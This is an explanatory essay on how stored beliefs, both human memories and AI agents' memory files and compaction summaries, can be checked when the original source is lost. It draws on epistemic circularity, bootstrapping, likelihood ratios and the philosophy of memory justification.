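# Verifying stored beliefs when no independent ground truth is available

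## What checking a stored belief involves

A stored belief is a claim that a system keeps and will act on, and verifying it means judging whether it is true. Philosophers of memory use the phrase more narrowly, for what a person believes without having it in mind at the moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* explains. Applying the phrase to software does not imply that the software has a mind. Ground truth is the fact itself, or a record of it reliable enough to settle whether the claim is true. When ground truth is unavailable, a checker has to judge the claim from other evidence. This problem faces people who rely on memory, organisations that rely on files, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry information from one task to the next.

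Suppose a company manages its purchasing with an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The agent's memory contains the line "Supplier contract ends 30 June", and someone has since deleted the contract file. The line may be right, or the agent may have misread the date, mistaken the end of a notice period for the end of the contract, or recorded a date that a later amendment changed. The line would be the same in every case, and the agent will use it to decide whether to renew the contract or let it lapse.

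### Why the source is usually missing

The source of a stored belief is usually unavailable when the belief is checked, because people and machines mostly write notes about things that will not stay in view. A note about something that will stay in view saves little effort. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a feature that lets the company's Claude models keep files between sessions. Whenever the feature is on, the model is instructed to assume that its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once, "might be reset at any moment", so it writes files to keep information it could otherwise lose.

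Sources also disappear for reasons unrelated to the note. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists finite storage, obsolescence and privacy among the reasons for an agent to delete information. A source that survives may be too expensive or slow to reread. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates the money and time needed for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one). Having the model Claude Fable 5 write a fresh 100,000-token summary for a single question would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents in use therefore leave the raw history in storage and work from a shortened version.

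If an agent is accurate about contracts still on file, that is some evidence that it is right about deleted ones, but weaker evidence than it seems. A company may well delete its old and much-amended contracts first, and those are the ones whose dates an agent is most likely to get wrong.

### Where an AI system keeps its beliefs

Human memory generally alters what enters it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*. It selects from the information, expands it and mixes in background information. Plato compared memory to a wax tablet that keeps an exact impression of what someone perceived, and many philosophers held some version of this storehouse view into the twentieth century, but psychologists gave it up. AI systems also alter what they keep. They hold beliefs in the model's weights, a running summary and a written memory, and how much a checker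 can see differs greatly among the three.

The weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model, and a date such as "30 June" is not written in them as readable text. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates memory inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion. It gives the best rating to stores outside the model, which can keep deletion logs and provenance, the record of where a belief came from. The usual way to find out what the weights hold is to ask the model. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) describes a simple version, which asks a question first without the relevant fact and then with it. If the model answers correctly the first time, it already has the fact. If it declines to answer and then gets the question right with help, the fact was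 missing. If it answers wrongly and then gets it right with help, the weights held something out of date. But someone must already know the right answer to score the test, so if the model confidently answers "30 June" for the deleted contract, the test cannot show whether that date is correct or out of date.

When a session outgrows an agent's context window, a model condenses the older part into a summary, and the agent works from that. This step is called compaction, and each later summary builds on the one before. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same things. The original session can't be reconstructed from the summary because, as *KVMem* (2026) states formally, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). For example,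 an agent's summary could say "contract ends 30 June" whether it read the contract or guessed the date.

As long as a session still exists, we can measure how often its summaries contain things that nothing in the session supports. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries that one widely used compressor wrote while an agent worked through tasks in simulated apps. They split the summaries into 26,881 entries and had an automated judge look for a source for each one, either in what the apps had returned or in the previous summary. The judge found no source for 17.9% of the entries. The rate was 3.4% for exact identifiers (the category that would probably include a contract date), 67.7% for open to-do items, and 86.1% for pending user requests. These rates are upper bounds, because the judge tended to err towards calling an entry unsupported.

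That is fairly reassuring about the contract date, but an entry can have a source and still be false. Since the previous summary counts as a source, a wrong date in one summary will pass as supported in the next. Unsupported entries also led to failures. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a summary entry. Only 4 of those 29 entries were supported by what the apps had returned.

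Whether anyone can read the summary depends on the supplier. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction as replacing older turns with a summary that Claude writes. In the default prompt for an early 2026 version of the feature, Anthropic asked for ordinary prose covering the state of the task, next steps and lessons learned. OpenAI's equivalent is an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so an overseer who wants to know whether it contains "30 June" has to ask the model.

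Written memory is the easiest of the three to inspect, since it usually consists of plain files. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, sorted by topic, that users can read, edit or delete. If a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts from the new date. Reading such a file is useful because it shows the user what the system will act on, but the file may contain no evidence about whether the deadline really moved.

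The same belief can be stored in several of these places at once. Foster calls this an unsolved problem for belief revision, because an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and model parameters, and only some of these contain sentences that someone could correct. Correcting the date in the memory file doesn't change a summary that already contains the old one.

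### Who does the checking

The agent can check its memory by rereading the file, asking itself the question again, or using its tools to search for other traces of the contract. But any conclusion it reaches about how reliable its memory is will rest partly on that same memory, a problem philosophers call epistemic circularity.

An overseer who sees only outputs is outside that circle but has less to examine. Auditors call this black-box access. The overseer can send queries and read the replies but cannot see weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) or other intermediate steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Such an overseer could ask for the contract date in twenty ways and see whether the answer changes.

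Overseers who can read the model's internals have further options, such as training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property like truth from the activations. Definitions of grey-box access differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it as a limited view of the internals, for instance word probabilities or some activations, and defines white-box access as a full view. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigations after something has gone wrong, and their grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and stored documents but no weights. For the contract, those logs might be more useful than the weights, since they could contain the text that the agent originally read.

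Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes of different sizes to detect lies by four large language models, giving the probes access to the models' internals one layer at a time, starting from the output. Access to the layer nearest the output made the crucial difference. Deeper layers brought diminishing returns, and on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, more access did not always improve detection. This result applies only partly to stored beliefs, because a model that faithfully reports the date in its memory is not lying, even if the date is wrong, so there is no lie to detect.

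A checker also needs access to evidence, not just to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. Text in the context window is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logged it, an agent's saved memory lasts longer, and weights and training data last longest. The developer tends to hold the durable evidence, out of reach of the company that first suffers the harm. Sometimes an overseer still has information that the agent has lost. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the British government institute's software for testing models, points out that compaction changes only what the model sees, while the full message history stays in storage. An overseer with that history can look up what the agent read about the contract, even though the agent itself has only a summary.

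### Two kinds of check

A correspondence check compares a belief with the thing it is about, or with evidence that the thing left behind. The contract is gone, but the supplier may have a signed copy, and a backup or an email from the day of signing may survive. A coherence check compares a belief with other beliefs, without gathering new evidence from the thing it is about. The agent might notice that its calendar has a renewal reminder for 31 May and that its budget notes show payments to this supplier ending in June. Both fit a contract that ends on 30 June.

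Whether a check compares a belief with the world or with another stored belief depends on what the checker does. An agent makes a correspondence check if it fetches the supplier's last invoice and reads the service period, but if it reads its own note about that invoice, it is comparing two stored beliefs. Triangulation, which compares several sources that could go wrong in different ways, can use both kinds of check.

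These names resemble those of two philosophical theories, which are about what makes a belief true rather than how to check it. On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it matches the facts. On the coherence theory, it is true because it is part of a suitably coherent system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes the coherence theory of truth from the view that coherence gives a person good reason to believe something, and observes that most modern defenders of the latter view either accept a correspondence theory of truth or take the notion of truth for granted. A checker can likewise treat coherence as a reason to believe something without treating it as what makes the belief true. The contract makes "30 June" true or false, even if it has been deleted, and the calendar and budget notes are at most signs of what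 it contained.

### How much a check is worth

Passing a check means little if false beliefs pass it too. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: how often true beliefs pass, divided by how often false beliefs pass. It combines with what the checker thought beforehand by multiplication, if the checker expresses probabilities as odds:

odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the checker starts with a probability of 0.70 that the contract ends on 30 June. The odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. The belief then passes a check that 95% of true beliefs and 90% of false ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 2.46 and the probability to 0.71. Passing barely changes the probability, even though nearly every true belief passes. If only 20% of false beliefs passed, the ratio would be 4.75, and a pass would raise the odds to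 about 11.1 and the probability to 0.92. The calculation for a failed check is the same, with failure rates in place of pass rates.

| True beliefs that pass | False beliefs that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The figures are invented, but the calendar reminder shows how a check can resemble the upper row. If the agent worked out the reminder from the date in its memory, the two would agree even if that date was wrong. An invoice from the supplier is more like the lower row, because the supplier's billing system had no access to the agent's notes. A check like the one in the upper row may still be worth running because it could fail. A pass raises the probability by only one point, but a failure lowers it by sixteen. According to the Stanford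 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some epistemologists hold a similar view about memory, namely that incoherence among recollections may weaken their justification even if coherence does not strengthen it.

A checker can multiply the ratios from several checks together only if the sources are conditionally independent. Two sources are conditionally independent when, given the truth, one source's report gives no further information about the other's. For reports A and B and a truth T, this means P(B | A, T) = P(B | T).

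Suppose two clerks had each been asked, before the deletion, to write down when the contract ends. Each clerk writes "30 June" 95% of the time if that is the right date and 20% of the time if it is not. If both read the contract and made their mistakes independently, two reports of "30 June" have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.75 × 4.75, about 22.6, and the probability that the date is right rises from 0.70 to 0.98. Now suppose the junior clerk never opened the contract and copied the date from the senior clerk's sheet. The two sheets would look the same as before, but the copy would match whether the senior clerk was right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.92, where the senior clerk's report alone had put it.

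Careful clerks tend to record the same date because both dates depend on the same contract, so seeing one date helps predict the other. Conditional independence allows for this. It requires only that the clerks have no further reason to agree, such as one copying the other or both reading the same smudged photocopy. Similarly, if an agent finds "30 June" in both its memory file and its running summary, but wrote the summary after reading the file, it has only one independent source for the date.

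## Whether memory can vouch for its own reliability

An agent whose only record of a contract date is its own note might ask how accurate its notes have been. If 97 of the last 100 were right, this one probably is too. But someone has to check those 100 notes, and if the agent does it by consulting its notes, it is relying on the memory it set out to test. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a test can show anything, mostly in relation to human perception, reasoning and memory.

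### The track-record argument

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave the problem its name. For Alston, a source of belief is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. The simplest way to show this is to collect a large sample of beliefs from the source and count the true ones. Applied to sense perception, the argument runs:

1. At time t₁, person S₁ formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
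2. At time t₂, person S₂ formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. The sample continues in this way, and 97% of the beliefs in it turn out to be true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

The argument becomes circular at the words "and p₁ is true". Suppose the belief is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To confirm it, Alston has to look out of the window, ask someone else to look, or examine a photograph, all of which rely on somebody's senses. Adding instruments doesn't avoid this, because a person eventually has to read them.

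The argument is circular because of the position of the person giving it, who will eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception if a critic keeps asking why anyone should accept the premises. The premises are all about goldfinches and the like and never include the conclusion, so this is not the plain logical circle of "p, therefore p". Alston adds that beings with some other way of finding out about goldfinches could use the same premises without any circle.

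Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises drawn from that source, and he thinks it plausible that memory is basic. One premise in an argument for memory's reliability might be "On Monday Anna remembered locking the office, and she had locked it." Anna could check this in her diary instead of relying on her memory of locking the office. But she would still need memory to know that the diary is hers and that she wrote the entry that day, and to keep count of her results.

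The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to use reason to prove that reason is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, which would not work because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who tries to check their memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable page. He objects that the picture cannot confirm the time if nothing can test the picture, and compares the attempt to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its contents are true. A second copy would reveal a smudge on the first, just as rereading a memory file can reveal that the agent misread it. But if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy will contain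 the same mistake.

### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a case that shows how a circular check can look like a proper one. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge. It happens to be reliable, but she has no evidence about that either way, and she has no other information about how much fuel is in the tank. In the version given by Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she does the following:

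1. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She trusts the gauge, and so believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and infers that the gauge was correct that day.
4. She does the same on nine more days, with various readings, and gets a match every time.
5. She concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and generalising from a good sample are all reliable. Reliabilism therefore implies that she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

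If Roxanne really had ten correct readings, she would have excellent evidence that the gauge is reliable, so her mistake is not in generalising from only ten days. Barnett calculates that if the gauge has five possible readings and a broken gauge picks among them at random, the chance that a broken gauge is right ten days running is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes generalising from the case by supposing that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single match would then prove that it is always right, and her procedure would give her that match on the first day.

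The fault must therefore lie in an earlier step. Roxanne took her belief about the tank from the gauge, so she would have written "match" in her notebook whatever the gauge read. A broken gauge would have produced the same ten matches, so her record has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should be as confident in the gauge as she was at the start.

### Knowing that the source is reliable first

One response is to reject Roxanne's step 2. The philosopher Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that a theory makes knowledge too easy unless it accepts that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Roxanne doesn't know that her gauge is reliable, so on this principle she can't learn from it that the tank is full.

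The principle is too weak because it doesn't require the knowledge of reliability to come first. Coherentists, who think beliefs gain support from fitting together, can accept the principle and still say that Roxanne comes to know about the fuel and the gauge at the same moment, once her beliefs fit together well enough. Her reasoning would be the same as before. To exclude that reasoning, the principle has to require that she know the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it, and independently of its readings.

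The stronger principle leads to an ancient puzzle, the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it from two claims:

- Before we can know anything through a source K, we have to know that K is reliable.
- Before we can know that K is reliable, we have to know that it has given us some true beliefs.

If both are right, nobody can learn anything from K. A second source could confirm some of K's beliefs, but we would first have to know that the second source is reliable, which would take a third. For example, an agent could check its memory file against its calendar and its calendar against its email archive. Its records are finite, so it will eventually have to rely on one it has already used. The circle is then a logical one, because the agent must know that the memory file is reliable before it can know that the memory file is reliable.

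Philosophers have tried to avoid this circularity by arguing that we can trust memory or perception without first showing that they are reliable. Reid held that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable, but then we need to know that common sense is reliable. Crispin Wright, drawing on Wittgenstein's late notebooks, argued that we are entitled to take some sources for granted because inquiry would be impossible otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this shows only that trusting those sources is practical, and gives no reason to think that they are accurate. An agent that trusted none of its memory could not finish any long task, but its need to trust some of its memory doesn't help it decide whether to believe a particular file.

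Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that requiring people to establish that their memory is reliable before they can know things by remembering over-intellectualises knowledge. A small child can know where the biscuits are by remembering, and has surely never considered whether memory is reliable. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, sees a dilemma for arguments that use a source to support its own reliability. If being justified in believing the premises takes very little, almost any source can be used to support itself. If it takes evidence that the source is reliable, the argument assumes its conclusion.

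### Whether the circle does any harm

Alston himself is surprisingly lenient about circular arguments. To justify a belief by an argument, a person must be justified in believing the premises, but Alston denies that they must already be justified in thinking the source of those premises reliable. If it looks to someone as though there is a tree in front of them, and they have no reason to suspect otherwise, they are justified in believing there is a tree. Requiring more starts a regress. If the look of the tree is not enough without a justified belief that such looks are reliable, then the look and that belief together should not be enough without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. The demand has to stop somewhere, and Alston thinks we may as well not make it in the first place.

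On this view, the track-record argument can give someone good reason to believe that perception is reliable, but it can't persuade a person who really doubts perception, because that person won't accept its premises. It may still help someone who relies on memory every day and wonders whether that is reasonable.

This distinction between having a justification and convincing a doubter explains part of what is wrong with circular arguments. It does not explain Roxanne's case, where nobody doubts the gauge and her reasoning still looks worthless. Alston also saw that anyone could use this defence. In a later book he observed that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, its track record could show this in the same way, and that when we ask about a source, we want to separate trustworthy sources from the rest. An overseer of an AI agent wants to do the same, but doesn't know whether the agent's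 notes are good, so it is little use to learn that they can support each other if they are.

A complete ban on such reasoning would exclude too much. The owner of a car might argue that it is reliable because they remember it starting every morning for three years. If nobody could rely on memory without first showing by some other means that memory is reliable, the owner could never make this argument, and nobody could show that anything else was reliable either. Some philosophers conclude that only some circular arguments are bad. It is foolish to ask a crystal ball about crystal balls when there are already plain signs that they don't work, and it is dogmatic to accept a witness's bare statement that he is honest. But a witness who talks for three hours gives the listener many chances to catch him in a contradiction. The car example seems to me a decisive objection to a complete ban, though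 it leaves open which uses of memory are sound.

Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake is to trust an unvetted gauge in the first place, and that circularity is not a separate fault. She shouldn't believe that the tank is full when she is planning a drive, so she shouldn't believe it when she is grading the gauge either. On this account, a person needs a reason to think a source reliable before believing what it indicates on any subject.

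This does not mean ignoring every source that nobody has vetted. Barnett calculates how much confidence such a source deserves from its expected reliability, the average of its possible reliabilities, weighted by how probable each one is:

expected reliability = Σ P(source is n% reliable) × n%

Suppose a person thinks a source that answers yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. Its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. If the source has no bias towards yes and answers yes to a question on which the person had no opinion, the person should be 75% confident that the answer is yes. Someone who becomes more than 75% confident will also become more confident that the source is perfect, without having tested it.

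Even a source that deserves trust can mislead in this way. Barnett adapts an example from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, in which Charles knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is perfect. If it is equally likely to be 95% or 100% reliable, he should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Instead, he becomes certain of every reading for a hundred days and infers from the flawless record that the barometer is perfect. An agent could easily make the same mistake. If it is 90% sure that a blurred scan reads "30 June" and stores "contract ends 30 June" without noting the doubt, it will later treat the date as settled. If it then counts that date as a success for its scan reader, it will overstate the reader's record.

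Barnett's explanation fits the gauge well, but it is less clear how it applies to memory. He suggests that people may trust their own faculties without prior evidence, but not external sources. A person's memory would count as a faculty, and a fuel gauge as an external source. An agent uses its memory file as a person uses memory, but it reads the file much as Roxanne reads the gauge, and other people or programs can edit the file without the agent noticing. I think the file is more like the gauge, so an agent should have some outside evidence that its files are reliable before depending on them heavily.

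### Whether the check could have failed

Titelbaum connects Roxanne's mistake with an old idea found in Francis Bacon and Karl Popper: an investigation that could not have counted against a claim cannot count in favour of it. Titelbaum defines a "no-lose investigation" of a claim by three conditions, all of which hold before it starts:

- The person is not yet justified in believing the claim.
- The person knows that the investigation will not justify them in believing that the claim is false.
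- The person knows that if the claim is true, they will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification should allow all three at once. To illustrate, he imagines a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. Giacomo talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king has still learned nothing about whether the rumour is true, because he arranged to hear such stories either way.

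Vogel had considered a similar explanation and doubted it, because people know they are conscious through a process that could never give the answer no, yet seems perfectly reliable. Titelbaum replies that a no-lose investigation, as he defines it, requires an earlier time at which the person is not justified in believing the claim. Anyone able to ask whether they are conscious is already justified in believing that they are, so the case doesn't meet his definition.

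He does make an exception for memory loss. Suppose someone has evidence for a claim and a reason to discount that evidence, and knows that by tomorrow they will have forgotten only the reason. Tomorrow they will be justified in believing the claim, even though they will have learned nothing new. Compaction can put an agent in a similar position if the summary keeps "contract ends 30 June" but omits "date taken from an unsigned draft".

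Weisberg proposed a different rule, under which conclusions drawn from some evidence can't support a further claim more strongly than the evidence itself does. Roxanne's evidence is ten dial readings, which by themselves don't support the claim that the gauge works, so her ten conclusions about the tank can't support it either. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that Weisberg rejects too much reasoning of this type, and that some fairly modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. Requiring that a check be able to fail is attractive in practice because a checker can usually tell in advance whether it can.

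The table gives the likelihood ratio for a single pass in each of four cases. "Guessing" means answering yes-or-no questions at random, and the broken gauge shows one of five readings at random.

| Check | Good source passes | Bad source passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the gauge with a belief taken from the gauge | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Ask a source that is always right or always wrong whether it is always right | 100% | 100% | 1 |
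| Ask a source that is always right or guessing whether it is always right | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Compare the gauge with a dipstick in the tank | 100% | 20% | 5 |

Asking a source about its own reliability can sometimes help. Reid's question fails because a liar can be expected to claim that he is honest, but someone who guesses might answer no. Suppose a source is equally likely to be perfect or guessing. If it says it is perfect, the probability that it is rises from ½ to ⅔. Barnett shows that the same source is more believable about somebody else. If it says another person is perfect, and that person was also equally likely to be perfect or guessing, the probability that the other person is perfect rises to ¾. The results differ because a guesser can rate other people too high or too low, but the only mistake it can make about itself is to say that it is perfect.

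### Testing memory against the present

In *The Reliability of Memory*, Hasan offers an argument for memory that could have failed and that he believes does not depend on memory. Someone seems to remember hearing crickets for the last few minutes, and hears crickets now. They could have been having countless other experiences, but they are having the kind the memory would lead them to expect. Coincidence is a poor explanation for this match, and a hidden cause that planted a false memory and also produced a matching sound would be a more complicated explanation than the memory being correct. Because the memory and the sound are both present to the mind at once, the person can compare them without recalling anything else.

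Hasan then generalises from this one case, arguing that if a memory matches the present, and not by luck, the person has some reason to trust other memories of the same kind. Similarly, if you think of a number between zero and a billion and somebody names it, you will suspect that they could have named a different number if you had thought of that one instead.

R. F. Harrod published an earlier version of this argument in 1942, and Robert Coburn found a flaw in it in 1960. Perhaps the sound has been coming and going at ten-minute intervals for more than ten hours, and the person's memory of a few minutes of steady chirping is false. By Harrod's reasoning, hearing the sound now supports this story more strongly than it supports the memory, because the pattern has lasted longer. Hasan answers that the story explains the sound but not why the person also has a memory that fits it.

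Another critic, Laurence BonJour, argued that people need memory to keep track of the steps in all but the simplest reasoning. Hasan replies that his own argument is short enough to hold in mind all at once, but admits that evidence about the limits of attention could prove him wrong.

Hasan accepts that if the crickets were silent, the person would have some reason to distrust their memory, so the check can fail. But it covers only apparent memories of a person's own experiences, and he concedes that one match may provide only modest support. It works best for things that tend to continue into the present, such as a sound or a tune, unlike the date in a deleted contract. An agent can check other entries in a similar way. If its summary records that it created a folder an hour ago, it can look for the folder.

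Another suggestion is that using memory to check memory is not circular, because memory is not a single source. Hasan notes that philosophers and psychologists commonly distinguish memory for events, facts and skills. If these belong to different systems, one can supply evidence about another. For example, someone who seems to remember practising a piano piece last year can test that memory by trying to play the piece, and they might fail.

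I doubt that this removes the circularity completely. There are only a few such systems, so if each needs support from another, the chain of support eventually returns to the first. Our evidence that the systems are separate also comes from experiments whose results somebody had to remember or write down. The suggestion is still useful in practice, because a checker usually wants to know whether one particular record is wrong, and a different kind of record may reveal that.

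### Thermometers without a standard

When we have nothing better to compare a source with, how much we can learn about its reliability from its own output depends partly on how it goes wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a suggestion by Alvin Goldman that if vision were unreliable, it would be unreliable at random. Random errors would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. But if vision were systematically wrong, its results would fit together and we would go on trusting it.

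Nineteenth-century physicists faced this problem with thermometers, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer gives correct readings between its fixed points only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this requires measuring the temperature by other means, but every other thermometer depended on a similar assumption about another substance.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is correct, all thermometers of that type must agree when they are in the same place. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. They agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where he had set them, but gave different readings at high temperatures because the glasses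 expanded differently. At most one of them could have been right. He also compared air thermometers filled with air at different densities, and he preferred these because they continued to agree closely.

Regnault could not check the true temperature, just as Roxanne could not see inside her tank. But he took each reading separately, so two thermometers could disagree, and some did. He also varied possible sources of error, such as the glass and the density of the air, whereas the buyer of several newspapers varies nothing that could affect whether the story is true. Still, if air expands unevenly in the same way whatever its density, all his air thermometers would have been wrong and still agreed.

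### When an AI system is in the circle

An AI system reasons in a circle when it judges its memory by results that came from that memory. Suppose an agent reads "contract ends 30 June" in its memory file, copies the date into a plan, later compares the plan with the file, and logs a match. A hundred such matches are no better evidence that the memory is reliable than the entries in Roxanne's notebook. Showing a model its own memory file and asking whether the file is accurate is close to Reid's example of asking a man whether he is honest. Repeated summaries can create a milder version of the problem, as when Min and Chen's automated judge accepted one summary as a source for the next.

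An agent can check its notes against a separate source even without the original document. Suppose the notes include public facts, such as the city where a supplier has its head office. The model's weights may hold the same facts, learned from text unrelated to the notes. Someone can ask the model for those facts without showing it the notes, then compare its answers with what the notes say. A wrong note will often disagree with the model's answer, so this check can reveal errors.

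Checking a note against the model's weights works only if the two are separate. If the agent wrote the note from what the model already believed, they will agree whether or not the belief is true. The same happens if the developer has since trained the model on the agent's notes. Suppose the model gives the noted answer 90% of the time when the note is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If training on the notes raises the 10% to 85%, the ratio falls to about 1.06.

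The weights probably contain nothing about a private contract, so this method can't confirm "30 June" directly. It can give some idea of how carefully the agent takes notes in general, but that is weaker evidence, since a city's name is easier to record correctly than a contract's end date.

An overseer who has kept the full message history can pick a hundred of the agent's notes at random, compare each with the original text and count the errors. This is Alston's track-record argument again, but it is not circular for the overseer, who can read the originals without relying on the agent's notes. The overseer does rely on their own eyes and memory, but the reliability of those is not in question here. The agent can use the result too, provided that the overseer stores it somewhere the agent cannot write. If the agent copies the score into its own memory file, it will later be relying on the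 file to judge whether the file can be trusted.

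## Beliefs that have lost their reasons

Checking a hundred notes against their originals gives an overseer an error rate for the agent's memory as a whole. It doesn't settle whether to trust a particular note whose basis is lost, such as a contract date that the agent may have read or only guessed. People, too, often remember a conclusion long after forgetting why they drew it. Philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs remain justified (reasonable to hold), especially when the beliefs never had a good basis.

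### Three problems about memory

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem of forgotten evidence with someone who believes that a man's name is Fred but can't recall how they learned it, perhaps from Fred himself or from a friend. The belief still seems reasonable. But evidentialists hold that a belief is justified only if it fits the evidence a person has, and this person has lost the evidence they started with.

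The problem of stored beliefs arises even when nobody has forgotten anything. Maria believes that she went to high school in Santa Fe. She still believes it while she is asleep or playing chess, and the belief seems no less justified then. Yet nothing in her mind at those times is about Santa Fe. This is awkward for internalists, who think that justification depends only on a person's mental life.

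The problem of forgotten defeat arises when someone forgets a reason to doubt a belief, which philosophers call a defeater. Suppose a man sees boxes in his basement. Later his wife tells him that the children have carried them outside to build a fort. He forgets the conversation and goes on believing that the boxes are in the basement. He has no new evidence that they are there, so it would be odd if forgetting had made his belief reasonable again. The same problem arises if he only guessed that there were boxes in the basement and has since forgotten that he was guessing.

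### What could justify such a belief

Alvin Goldman's version of reliabilism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, treats memory as a process that takes in an earlier belief and gives back the same belief later. The later belief is justified if two conditions hold:

- The earlier belief was justified.
- Memory tends to give back true beliefs when it takes in true ones.

The person doesn't have to remember the evidence or be thinking about the belief, so this accounts for both Fred's name and Maria's school. A guess fails the condition that the earlier belief was justified, even if the person remembers the guess accurately. The belief about the boxes fails too, because the wife's remark had removed its justification before the man forgot the remark.

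Meeting these conditions is enough for justification but may not be necessary. The philosopher Matthew Frise imagines someone who holds a groundless belief about the past and independently reconstructs the event in memory. If such reconstructions are reliable, the belief now has a good source as well as a bad one, and a reliabilist has to count it as justified.

Another answer appeals to how things seem to the person now. John Pollock argued in 1986 that someone who seems to remember something is justified in believing it unless they have a reason for doubt. Fred's name comes to mind as something known, which is enough to justify the belief. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman add that people have other present evidence, such as their general experience of forming beliefs for good reasons and remembering fairly accurately. Maria's belief is harder to account for because she doesn't seem to remember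 anything while she is asleep. Defenders say that her disposition to remember her school justifies the belief, and critics ask why a mere disposition should count as evidence.

On this view, once a person has forgotten that a belief was a guess, and it seems to them like a memory, they are justified in holding it. Feldman and Matthew McGrath defend a similar verdict about the boxes. The man has to take some attitude to the question, and he has a vivid memory of boxes and no remembered reason to doubt it. Giving up the belief or suspending judgment would be strange. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that he still has a defeater if he remembers that there was some reason for doubt but not what it was.

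On a third view, memory preserves whatever justification a belief had. Philosophers use "preservationism" for two separate claims. The first is that a justified belief stays justified for as long as memory keeps it, which covers the cases of Fred and Maria but implies nothing about guesses. The second is that memory can never add justification, so a belief that began as a guess stays unjustified. The philosopher Alexander Jackson summarizes this as "garbage in, garbage out". Thomas Senor argues from parity that if forgetting good evidence doesn't make a belief less justified, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't make it more justified. Jennifer Lackey replies that the two kinds of forgetting need not have matching effects.

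| View | Fred's name | Maria's school while she sleeps | A guess, after the person forgets it was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism | Justified, if memory is reliable | Justified, if memory is reliable | Not justified, unless a reliable process also supports it |
| Seeming to remember | Justified | Justified only if a disposition to remember is enough | Justified, unless there is a reason for doubt |
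| Preservation, with nothing added | Justified | Justified | Not justified |

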